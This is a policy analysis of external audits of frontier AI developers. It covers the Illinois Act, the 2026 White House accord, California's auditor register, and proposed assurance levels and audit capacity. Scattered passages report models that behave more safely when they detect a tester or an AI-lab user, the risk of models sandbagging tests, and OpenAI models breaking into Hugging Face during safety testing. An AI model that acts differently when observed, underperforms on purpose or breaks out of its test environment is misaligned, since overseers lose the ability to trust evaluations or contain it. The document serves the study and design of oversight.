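The access rule refers only to "materials" and does not mention interviews, live systems or tests of a model. An auditor might want to send test messages through every route to a company's models, a check that might have exposed the missing filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms. The company could object that "materials" does not cover a live system. The auditor could reply that accepted auditing practice values direct observation over documents, but the Act has no procedure for settling the dispute.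 The auditor's best protection is that the report must describe the methods and the kinds of information reviewed, so it can record the company's refusal.

### "Substantially complied"

The auditor must report whether the company "has substantially complied with the requirements of this Section". "This Section" is section 10, although Levi and colleagues and another law firm, Cooley (2026), describe the audit as covering the whole Act. Section 10 covers the framework, the report that must accompany each new model, the summaries of internal risks sent to the state, the limits on redaction and a ban, like California's, on false statements. Other sections set the deadlines for reporting serious incidents and the protections for whistleblowers. An auditor could therefore give a company a favourable report without checking whether it told the state about an incident on time.

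Most of the audit will depend on the company's framework. As in California, the framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, and the company must then follow it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights calls this a "relatively modest" audit because it checks whether the company follows its framework, not whether the framework is adequate. Suppose a company promises in its framework that a senior committee will review the safeguards against biological weapons before each release. The auditor can check that the committee did so, but the company will have kept its promise even if the committee approved weak safeguards.

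The company also controls the standard it is audited against. It can weaken its framework at any time, under the same 30-day publication rule as in California. A company that missed several monthly security tests could promise only "regular" tests the following year. It could also keep its stricter promises in a separate document, as Anthropic already does in California. The Illinois audit would cover only the framework published to satisfy the law.

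Auditors could reasonably disagree about what "substantially" means, because the Act does not define it. Suppose a company kept 49 of the 50 commitments in its framework but broke the other by releasing a model without testing whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. An auditor who counted commitments would find 98% compliance, while one who weighed each by the harm it was meant to prevent would probably conclude that the company had not substantially complied. The second approach better suits a law about catastrophic risk, but the Act does not require it.

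Readers may learn more from the rest of the report. The auditor must describe and explain every material deviation, give the rationale for it, and make any recommendations for improvement. The report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real power. A finding that the head of safety could not delay a release would be important evidence about safety, even if the company had kept every promise in its framework.

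A favourable audit does not protect the company from a fine. The Act penalises a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", with no allowance for substantial compliance. The Attorney General could fine a company for a deviation described in the audit report, even if the company passed the audit. Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and advises companies to review the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential. This makes the audit more useful to the state, but also gives companies a stronger incentive to persuade their auditors that a deviation was not material.

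### Auditing standards for a new subject

Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" means the AICPA's rules for auditing financial statements. No equivalent exists for the safety of frontier models, which was the main objection from NetChoice, a technology trade group. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Veto Request*, Bos (2026) argued that companies cannot comply with standards that do not exist, and asked Pritzker to veto the bill or at least remove the audit requirement.

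General auditing rules require an auditor to plan the work, gather enough evidence, test samples and document the conclusions. Accountants already apply similar rules to subjects other than money, as in SOC 2 reports. An auditor could use the general rules to check whether two people had approved every copy of a company's model weights, but the rules would not specify how many attacks a safeguard should withstand or how to recognise a model that deliberately did badly on a test. "Best practices" might eventually cover such questions, but experts do not yet agree on the answers.

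The Act also does not specify whether the auditor must provide reasonable assurance or only limited assurance, which accountants normally settle before they begin. Two auditors could therefore do very different amounts of work and both claim to have met the standard. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggests that the state's emergency management agency, which administers the Act, publish non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate. The guidance could specify the level of assurance and the period each audit must cover.

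### Who gets the full report

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. The statute also requires it to "transmit a copy of the redacted report to the Agency and the Attorney General". Cooley writes that the company must publish a redacted version and "provide the audit report" to the state, which wrongly implies that officials receive the full text. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the rule correctly.

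Officials can also ask to see the report, but the company may redact that copy too. A request might still be useful. The Act allows "appropriate" redactions to the published copy, without defining the word, but for requests it refers to a list of permitted reasons: trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and compliance with other laws. If a company had removed more than the list allows, officials could insist on a fuller version.

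The Act gives state officials no routine right to an unredacted audit report, whereas the EU's AI Office routinely receives developers' reports on their models almost unredacted. The Act does exempt any unredacted audit report the state holds from public-records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain one occasionally, perhaps from a cooperative company or through a lawsuit.

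The permitted reasons would probably hide some kinds of failure much more often than others, as these invented findings illustrate.

| Auditor's finding | Could the company redact it? |
|---|---|
| The release committee approved a model two days after its release | Hard to justify |
| The head of safety had no power to delay a release | Hard to justify |
| Former contractors could still copy the model weights | Yes, for cybersecurity, at least until the company fixed the problem |
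| A filter missed certain questions about biological weapons | The questions, yes, but probably not the fact that the filter failed |

A company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the information itself. Nobody outside the company has to approve the redactions before publication, and the auditor has already signed the report by then. The following year's auditor could compare the full and redacted versions, because the redaction rules are part of section 10. The company must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

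State officials might not read the audit reports closely. The Act requires them to review reports of serious incidents, but not to review audits. New York City's enforcement department looked at published audits but overlooked most of the potential violations that state auditors later found in them. An Illinois auditor who signs a careless report also faces no penalty under the Act, which fines only developers.

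### The price of skipping an audit

The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, just below the level at which the law applies, and 0.005% for a company with $20 billion. The EU's maximum penalty, 3% of revenue, would be $600 million for the larger company.

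A company that cared only about fines might find it cheaper to skip the audit, but it would have trouble hiding that. From January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state or pay $1,000 for each day it is late, and the state must publish a list of those that have filed. Outsiders can then check whether each company on the list has published an audit report. New York City has no such list of employers, so a missing audit there proves little.

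### Supporters and critics

OpenAI and Anthropic testified for the bill. Akerman reports that Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez said the law would help "establish a baseline that every leading AI developer is expected to meet". WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* quotes OpenAI's Chris Lehane, who praised the bill's "clear expectations" on safety and accountability. OpenAI had earlier supported another Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophes, although Lehane later said the company had never supported the liability shield.

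OpenAI and Anthropic also have commercial reasons to support the law. OpenAI wants several states to pass similar laws that together act as a national standard. Both companies already publish frameworks, so complying may cost them less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing. Schweikert reports that Anthropic, the state agency, Senate Republicans and the nonprofit Secure AI were among those who requested or recommended the amendments on who can be an auditor and how to protect company secrets.

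Several trade groups opposed the law, including Chamber of Progress, whose partners include Google, Apple and Amazon. Its chief executive called the audit system "all liability and no standards". The Consumer Technology Association argued that there were too few qualified auditors. The Computer and Communications Industry Association wanted Illinois to study whether audits were feasible before requiring them, as Virginia and Connecticut had chosen to do.

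Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify as auditors at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and AI researchers may lack audit experience or independence. But firms have little reason to train AI auditors until companies have to hire them. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argues that the law will create this demand and that the 18 months between signing and the first audits give the industry time to prepare. In New York City, auditors of hiring software did appear, but the quality of their work varied widely, which partly supports both views.

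Bos (2026), in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Opposition Testimony*, called the audit "theater", arguing that no auditor could judge compliance with undefined terms. Some of those terms, such as "unreasonable" catastrophic risk, do not appear in the final Act. The criticism applies better to the term "substantially complied" and to vague promises in companies' own frameworks. The state could issue guidance on what "substantially complied" means, but only the companies can make their promises more specific.

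Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of small AI companies, objected to the cost for start-ups. The $500 million revenue threshold exempts nearly all of them from the audit, though Kudon told legislators that this is "actually not that much money" in a fast-growing industry. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab worried instead that modest rules like these could "get locked in as the long-term norm".

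### Letting a federal regime stand in

Even the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, Daniel Didech, would have preferred a federal law. "The states shouldn't be doing this," Didech said, according to Akerman. The Act therefore lets a company comply with an equivalent federal regime instead, if the state agency has designated one. The federal rules must do the following:

- require incident reports at least as strict as those in Illinois
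- aim to detect or reduce catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way
- require independent audits that are equivalent or stricter

The federal rules may be a law, a regulation or a guidance document, and they do not have to require incident reports to Illinois. The audit condition is new; the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the corresponding clauses in California and New York cover only incident reporting. A federal regime without mandatory audits could therefore replace part of those states' laws but not the Illinois Act. The federal audits must also cover incident reporting, which section 10 does not expressly require of Illinois's audits.

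A company that opts for the federal regime and then breaks its rules also violates the Illinois Act. Akerman points out that Illinois could enforce federal requirements that the federal government chooses not to enforce.

### Threats from Congress and the courts

Congress could also override the Act. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would bar states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The ban would probably cover Illinois's audits. In exchange, the draft would require federal audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

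The two representatives then introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill based on the draft, but Congress had not passed it by early December. In an opinion piece for Fortune (2026), a member of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for safety laws, described a continuing fight over whether federal law should override state laws. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks this could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws. Pritzker has asked the new Congress for federal rules on AI safety, according to CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming*.

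No lawsuit against the Act appears to have been reported by early December 2026, but one would not be surprising. The Trump administration opposes state regulation of AI developers, and the Justice Department has a task force looking for state AI laws to challenge. The department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, which the state repealed before it took effect.

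Before the Illinois law was signed, Akerman considered three likely challenges to it. A company could argue that the law forces it to speak, that terms such as "expert-level assistance" are too vague, or that one state is regulating the national AI industry. The firm thought the law would probably survive all three. The law requires companies to disclose mostly factual information about their safety procedures, whereas xAI had argued that Colorado's law forced developers to take sides on which kinds of discrimination were acceptable. Akerman did not expect courts to seriously consider a challenge before mid-to-late 2027, which would leave little time for a ruling before the first audits are due to begin.

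## The 2026 White House accord and the question of who may audit

Six AI companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, a year before Illinois will require any developer to do so. On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the accord applies to today's models.

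*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four commitments. First, each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment. These controls should cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from getting into other systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess whether the controls work. Fourth, an independent committee of the board should receive reports from all these people and make sure the company acts on them.

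The accord is voluntary, like the 2023 White House commitments. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text leaves open making the measures law later. Amazon and Microsoft made the 2023 commitments but are not among the accord's six signatories. In an important improvement on the 2023 text, which made nobody responsible for monitoring compliance, each signatory has promised to bring in an outsider to do some checking.

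### Deadlines for hiring, but not for finishing

The accord set no deadlines. The White House published some after the companies met Trump's AI task force on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | What each company promised | What the promise leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | To form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and powers |
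| 31 December 2026 | To hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | To announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls | How long the timeline can be |
| 31 January 2027 | To have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict the standards must be |
| 31 January 2027 | To aim for a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | What happens if the committee finds a failure |

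(The December list has SpaceX in place of xAI. Elon Musk runs both.)

The auditor may start a month before the company's standards for its controls exist, which is awkward because those standards are the obvious criteria for the audit. An early start could help if the auditor spots vague wording before the standards are final. But an auditor who helps write the standards will later be checking their own work.

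The board's review will probably come too early to draw on a serious audit, because it takes months to test whether a control works consistently. The committee will have to rely mostly on what managers and the internal team tell it. If a company announces in February that its board has confirmed compliance with the accord, the announcement will be a self-declaration, even if the company has an auditor under contract.

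The auditor's job has also become less clear. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work. In the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". The internal controls are meant to monitor models, and an auditor who took part in that monitoring would be less able to judge it impartially.

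Anthropic has come closest to naming an auditor, because it mentioned the accord when it announced METR's new access in October. None of the other five appears to have named an auditor by early December. METR should count under the accord, which allows "an auditor or evaluator", but the December promise mentions only an auditor. METR has mostly assessed the risks from Anthropic's models, so Anthropic might still need someone to check its controls systematically.

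### An auditor without a definition

Desai, the chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, argues that the accord leaves "a critical gap". The accord does not specify who is qualified to do the assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. It also lets the company set the scope and criteria of the audit. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and the company does not have to publish them.

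Schellman sells this kind of assessment, as the article discloses, and it certified the AI management system of one signatory, Anthropic. It would gain if the companies had to use accredited auditors. However, anyone can check the criticism against the accord, which is two pages long. The conflict of interest matters more for Desai's proposed remedies, most of which would not favour Schellman over its rivals. They include disclosing commercial relationships before the work begins, using defined criteria and having someone independent review the auditors' work. Desai recommends accreditation only "where appropriate", and accepts that neither accountants nor technical evaluators are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

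The White House could have adopted a more detailed definition. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, appeared eleven days before the accord. Under its conditions, AI companies may not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them or make any payment depend on the findings. Evaluators must keep full editorial control and disclose their methods, access and terms of work. Whether Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, would qualify depends on what other business the two companies do together.

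The letter also asks companies to use several evaluators and let them report where they disagree. This would give evaluators more work, but it would also help readers notice when one of them is too lenient.

### Two audits that meet the same pledge

Suppose two companies each have 20 ways for people to send messages to their models, such as a public app, business accounts and platforms for contractors. Both say that filters against biological weapons run on all 20.

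Company A hires a consulting firm that already earns much more from advising the company than it will from the audit. Over two weeks, two consultants read the company's policies, interview three managers and send test messages through three of the 20 routes. They report privately to the board committee. Company B hires a firm with which it has no other business. Over five months, a team of eight interviews engineers, tests all 20 routes and compares the number of messages the models handled with the number the filters examined. It publishes a summary that includes what it could not check.

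Both companies can say they hired an external auditor to assess their controls. Company A's auditor may not be independent in any useful sense, but the accord has no definition that would rule that auditor out.

Now suppose that a company's filters are off on one route. If A's auditor chose three routes at random, it would have a 3 in 20 chance of finding the gap, or 15%, and would miss it 85% of the time. A reader who started out 80% confident that A had no gap should then, after a clean report, be

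0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.85) = 0.80 / 0.97 ≈ 82%

confident. If A picked the three routes itself and knew which one was unfiltered, a clean report would tell the reader nothing. A clean report from B's auditor would bring the reader close to certainty, provided that the list of routes was complete and the tests were reliable.

Even good tests can mislead an auditor. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, describes an experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. When the user seemed to work for an AI lab, the models' answers tended to be more cautious. The effects were small on average, but an auditor who tests a model through an employee's account may see slightly safer behaviour than a customer would. Transluce's leader, Jacob Steinhardt, said the written reasoning of newer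 models no longer shows that they have recognised the user, which makes the problem harder to detect.

Access to documents is not enough either. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none. Auditors mainly need access to people, who can explain which documents matter. The accord guarantees neither kind of access.

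### California's register of auditors

California has started to define AI auditors in law. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813, which his office called the first safeguards of their kind in the country, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

AB 1405 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the definition, which covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. SB 53 requires developers to follow their safety frameworks, so an audit of whether they do would probably count. But AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to have an audit, and the audits companies have promised under the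 accord will begin two years before the register has to open.

The law fills several of the gaps in the accord:

- The auditor may not have a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as one.
- Auditors may not check systems or controls that they materially helped to design or run.
- Someone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit as the company's employee must wait 12 months before auditing it.
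- The report must describe the audit's limitations, including material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access.

These rules might disqualify Company A's consultants because of their advisory income. If the audit's scope covered all 20 routes, their report would also have to disclose that they tested only three. But the auditor gives the report only to the company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state.

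An earlier draft would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version bans them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and apply to the company days later. Legislators also postponed the start from 2027 to 2029.

Registering is much easier than getting a licence. An auditor submits contact details, any certifications, a description of their services and a standard operating procedure, and pays a fee. The auditor's team must have the skills for the job, but the law doesn't set an exam or a minimum level of experience. The agency can add professional standards. The register must state prominently that California does not endorse the auditors on it.

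The agency can investigate an auditor after someone reports misconduct, and can remove the auditor from the register. Enforcement therefore relies on complaints, an approach that failed in New York City. A company has no reason to complain about a lenient report, and outsiders may never see the report. The auditor's own employees are most likely to know of misconduct, and AB 1405 protects them from retaliation if they report a violation.

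The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its rules on independence and the contents of reports if they follow their own professional standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This spares accountants from following two sets of rules, but it relies on standards that the profession developed mainly for other work.

### Independent verification organisations

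SB 813 concerns "independent verification organisations", outside bodies that would check AI systems and models. In an analysis of an earlier draft, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described them as auditors that a state agency has designated for their demonstrated expertise. Designation would be a higher status than a place on the register, because the state would have judged the organisation's competence.

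The requirements for the status are not yet settled. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, SB 813 asks the Government Operations Agency to convene working groups to establish standards and procedures. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes a more ambitious January draft that would have created a California AI Standards and Safety Commission, and names the organisation Fathom as the bill's sponsor.

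The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both California bills. According to Xinhua, the group argued that the state was creating its own system while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both bills and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements.

Virginia has not yet decided whether to license verification organisations. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission on technology and science to study the question and recommend legislation, according to the Transparency Coalition. The coalition, an advocacy group that advised legislators in Illinois and California, expects a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study proceeds as planned. None of the three laws has yet produced a licensed auditor of frontier AI.

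### Whether to license auditors

A state that licenses auditors can turn away incompetent ones before they do damage. Licensing can also give auditors a reason to resist a client, because losing a licence would be worse than losing next year's contract. The Transparency Coalition compares this to financial auditing, where the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the books of the energy company Enron. But neither the licences Andersen's accountants held nor the firm's reputation prevented that failure.

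In Gujarat, too, auditors who could lose their licences often reported false readings until researchers changed their incentives and rechecked their work. Licensing is therefore likely to help only if the state can detect bad audits.

Deciding what a licensing exam should test is also hard. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to, and that experts disagree about the main risks. An exam could test general skills such as sampling and record-keeping, but not how to detect whether a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, because there is no agreed method for that yet.

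Strict requirements could also leave too few auditors. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, because nobody can audit a role they don't understand. Many people with that knowledge work for AI companies, and a 12-month wait would temporarily exclude some of the best candidates. Dropping the wait would make more auditors available, but they might be checking their own recent work.

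A shortage of auditors would not necessarily make them more independent, even though companies would have fewer lenient firms to choose from, because there are also very few clients. An auditor that worked for two of the six signatories could lose half its income from such work if one left.

Licensing would not prevent auditors from growing too close to the companies they check. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor, told Krywko that placing auditors among a company's staff is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The licensing body could also be captured. AI companies and audit firms can afford to send experts to every meeting of a working group, while members of the public mostly cannot. Developers would have reason to argue for easy audits, and established auditors would have reason to argue for licensing rules that keep out new competitors.

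For now, a register with random rechecks looks more useful than a full licence. The state could remove auditors whose work failed a recheck, and the results would help it learn which qualifications predict good audits. AB 1405 provides the register but does not require the rechecks.

Giving legal protection to companies that pass would create the greatest risk. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes an early draft under which certification could have shielded developers from liability in civil lawsuits. Xinhua's and the Transparency Coalition's accounts of the enacted law mention no such protection, but other states could revive the idea.

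Protection from liability would encourage companies to volunteer for audits, and it seems fair to treat a company that invited scrutiny better than one that avoided it. But it would also make a lenient auditor much more valuable to developers. Suppose a developer faces a 1% chance each year of paying $5 billion in damages, an expected cost of $50 million. If passing an audit halved that chance, the pass would be worth $25 million a year, whether or not the safeguards worked. People harmed by the model could lose their claims because of an auditor they did not choose. A legislature could reduce these risks by limiting the protection to the controls the auditor tested and withdrawing it if a second team found the report was wrong.

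## A proposed scale of audits for frontier AI developers

A company can keep its promise under the White House accord by hiring either two consultants for two weeks or a team of eight for five months. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that would let readers tell such audits apart. Each level specifies how long the auditors work, what they can see and what they must accept without checking.

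The proposal covers third-party checks that rely on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims. They would also assess its practices against its policies, the law and industry best practice, so their work would go beyond a pure compliance review. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Brundage and colleagues compared this list with 300 recent AI incidents and found that it covered all of them except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or did little harm.

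Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC. These organisations would gain from more demand for audits.

### The four levels

| Level | Duration | What the auditors can see | Rough cost | When it might be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Weeks to a few months | One AI system, with its safeguards on or off, and a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already feasible in January 2026 |
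| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months | Some of the inner workings of the main systems, samples of logs, internal safety documents and staff from several teams | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | All models, training data, decisions and relevant staff messages | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | The same, with tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

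Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for every developer whose systems are no more than a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. Their dates for both assumed that large investments would begin soon. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

### One claim at each level

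Suppose a company says it tested a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it on 1 June. It ran the tests on 20 May, but then trained the model further the following week and released the new version without testing it again.

At AAL-1, the auditors examine one system. They run their own tests with the filters switched off, for example to see whether the model can write working code for a cyberattack. If they find nothing, that is useful evidence about the model, but it doesn't show whether the company ran its own tests on time. To check that, the auditors have little more than a signed statement and a few interviews, which they take largely at face value. They would probably miss the extra training. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report among the first AAL-1 audits, but acknowledge that some other industries would not call work at this level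 an audit.

At AAL-2, the auditors also look at how the company makes decisions. They rerun a sample of its tests, read the release checklist and ask staff what happened. If their sample included the training logs, the auditors would see that work on the model continued after 20 May. They could also compare the tested and released models' statistical signatures, which are patterns in the outputs that help to identify a model. This kind of access would probably have settled the dispute over which model was running Google's Deep Think.

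But AAL-2 auditors still assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is deceiving them. If a manager had invented a second set of test results and dated it 30 May, the auditors might well accept it.

AAL-3 auditors have access to everything the company does and follow major training runs and releases as they happen. They would know by the end of May that the tests were out of date. To escape detection, an invented result would also have to match staff messages and records of how the company used its computing power. The auditors still have to trust their monitoring tools, and readers have to trust that at least one auditor is honest and competent.

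An AAL-4 audit should convince even a reader who expects the company to cheat at every opportunity. Several teams, chosen independently, make unannounced inspections, offer rewards to whistleblowers and take apart sample chips to look for tampering. Cryptographic records link the model that the company tested to the one it released. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as an agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would trust the other's claims. A completely new way of cheating could still succeed.

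No level of audit can fix a badly worded claim. A company that claims to test its models "before release" could still use an untested model internally for months. The claim also doesn't cover whether the testing itself was safe. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during safety testing. A company could later release such a model and truthfully say that it had tested it first.

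Real audits may not fit into one level. METR's autumn study at Anthropic had the length and staff interviews typical of AAL-2, but it lacked the direct tests of the unreleased models that even an AAL-1 audit would include. Publishing only a single level for work like this would hide the most important gap. Brundage and colleagues would also require a report to list its exclusions and the reasons for them, which would tell readers more than the level alone.

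### GovAI's narrower review

In May 2025, Homewood and colleagues had published a more modest proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Companies would volunteer for review, and reviewers would check only whether a company follows its own safety framework. Brundage and Homewood worked on both papers, so the two proposals are not independent endorsements of outside checks. Homewood and colleagues offer companies three versions of the review.

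| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the Big Four accounting firms | The same, with an AI evaluation firm | The same, with experts in particular risks |
| Evidence | Mainly public documents, organisation charts and board minutes | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also daily operations, system logs and tests of models |
| Criteria | The framework as written | A short list of specific controls | A full list of specific controls |
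| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| What a failure delays | Nothing | Certain actions, until the company complies in a few key areas | Certain actions, until the company complies in key areas |
| Timing | No fixed schedule | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The Big Four (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) have long experience of compliance work and of handling secrets, but Homewood and colleagues rate their expertise in AI as low. Evaluators such as METR have the opposite strengths. A joint team could cover both, although it might be harder to tell who was responsible for a mistake.

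The minimalist audit would be almost useless to the public, though it can still help the company's board. An accountant could read the framework and the board minutes without seeing a test result, and the company could announce the review without revealing that the company had failed it. The nuclear power industry's own review body similarly keeps its findings confidential but lets a plant disclose that a review took place.

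Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve compliance, because people tend to work more carefully when they know that someone will check. Employees may also tell a reviewer about problems they have not reported to senior managers. Some companies decide how much risk to accept partly by looking at what their competitors have released, so evidence from a review that a competitor is keeping its promises could reduce the pressure to rush.

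Audits require fees and managers' time, and they risk leaks and wrong verdicts. A wrong verdict either creates false confidence in a noncompliant company or damages the reputation of a compliant one. A company could save money by reviewing itself first and fixing what it finds. This would make it safer, but the outside auditor would then see the company at its best.

### The industry's account

AI companies describe outside checks more cautiously. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, sets out its member firms' practices in a technical report on third-party assessments. It explains that under most frameworks, a company's own staff first assess what a model can do and then whether the safeguards are good enough. Outsiders can support either stage by confirming results, applying independent methods, or supplying expertise the company lacks. The Forum recommends such assessments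 "where appropriate".

This kind of help can be valuable. A biologist who spots a flaw in a company's test for weapons knowledge may do more for safety than an auditor who confirms that the test took place on time. But the Forum describes outsiders as supplementing the company's own process, whereas Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and widen an inquiry when they find something worrying. An auditor needs that freedom to follow evidence to something the company has overlooked, such as Anthropic's contractor platforms.

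### Too few auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. Irwin (2026) reports in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that too few people have the skills needed for a strong system of outside oversight, and that training more may take longer than many expect. A Massachusetts proposal for such a system would give outside bodies models in advance and allow them to question the companies.

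How serious the shortage is depends on the level of audit. Suppose an AAL-2 audit takes ten people six months and an AAL-3 audit takes 30 people a full year. Auditing a dozen companies annually would then require the equivalent of 60 full-time staff at AAL-2 and 360 at AAL-3. The existing field could perhaps supply 60, although its members already have other work, but the AAL-3 audits could require everyone in it.

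Brundage and colleagues similarly think that broad coverage is feasible at the lower levels but not yet at the highest. To find more auditors, they suggest training academics and graduate students, letting lead auditors subcontract to specialists, and accrediting people in particular skills. These steps are sensible, but new graduates can't quickly replace people who have spent years testing frontier models.

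### Models that change before the audit ends

A developer may replace its model twice during a four-month audit. Axios reports that fast development and rising computing costs are putting pressure on outside testers just as models become harder to measure.

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how much work a single investigation can involve. After the Hugging Face attack, METR had to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (pieces of words) long, and 1.2 million fragments of files. It used AI to read them and spent roughly $400,000 on this alone, as much as Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit. METR also could not be sure that its AI assistants were describing the other models' actions accurately.

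METR had to ask OpenAI repeatedly to raise the limit on how much text METR could process, which eventually rose from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. OpenAI agreed, but this still left the company under investigation in control of how fast the investigators could work. An auditor's contract should settle such limits in advance.

Brundage and colleagues propose checking each part of a company as often as it tends to change. Auditors would study management and safety culture once or twice a year, review new models and serious incidents as they occur, and use automatic monitoring for anything that can change overnight. They would state which model version and settings each conclusion applied to, and the conclusion would lapse if either changed significantly.

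An audit that lapses when the products change significantly is less misleading than an ISO certificate that stays valid for three years regardless. But the system would work only if auditors could tell a significant change from a trivial one, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on how to do so. If the rule is too strict, audits will lapse so often that customers start to ignore the warnings, and if it is too loose, companies can describe large changes as minor updates.

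Monitoring might also help with models that behave better when they recognise a tester. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors need to "sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking." Steinhardt objected that reading a random sample of conversations does not help to anticipate new problems. Auditors probably need both samples, which show how people are using a model now, and tests, which can show what it might do in situations that have not yet arisen.

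### Keeping secrets from the auditor, and from the company

To reduce the risk of leaks, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors work on company premises or on monitored devices and face legal penalties for misusing information. They also borrow from company mergers the idea of a "clean team", a few people who see confidential files but take no part in decisions that could exploit the information.

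The auditors also need to keep their test questions secret. A secure test environment can hide the questions from the company and the model's details from the auditors. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have taken part in trials of such an environment, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

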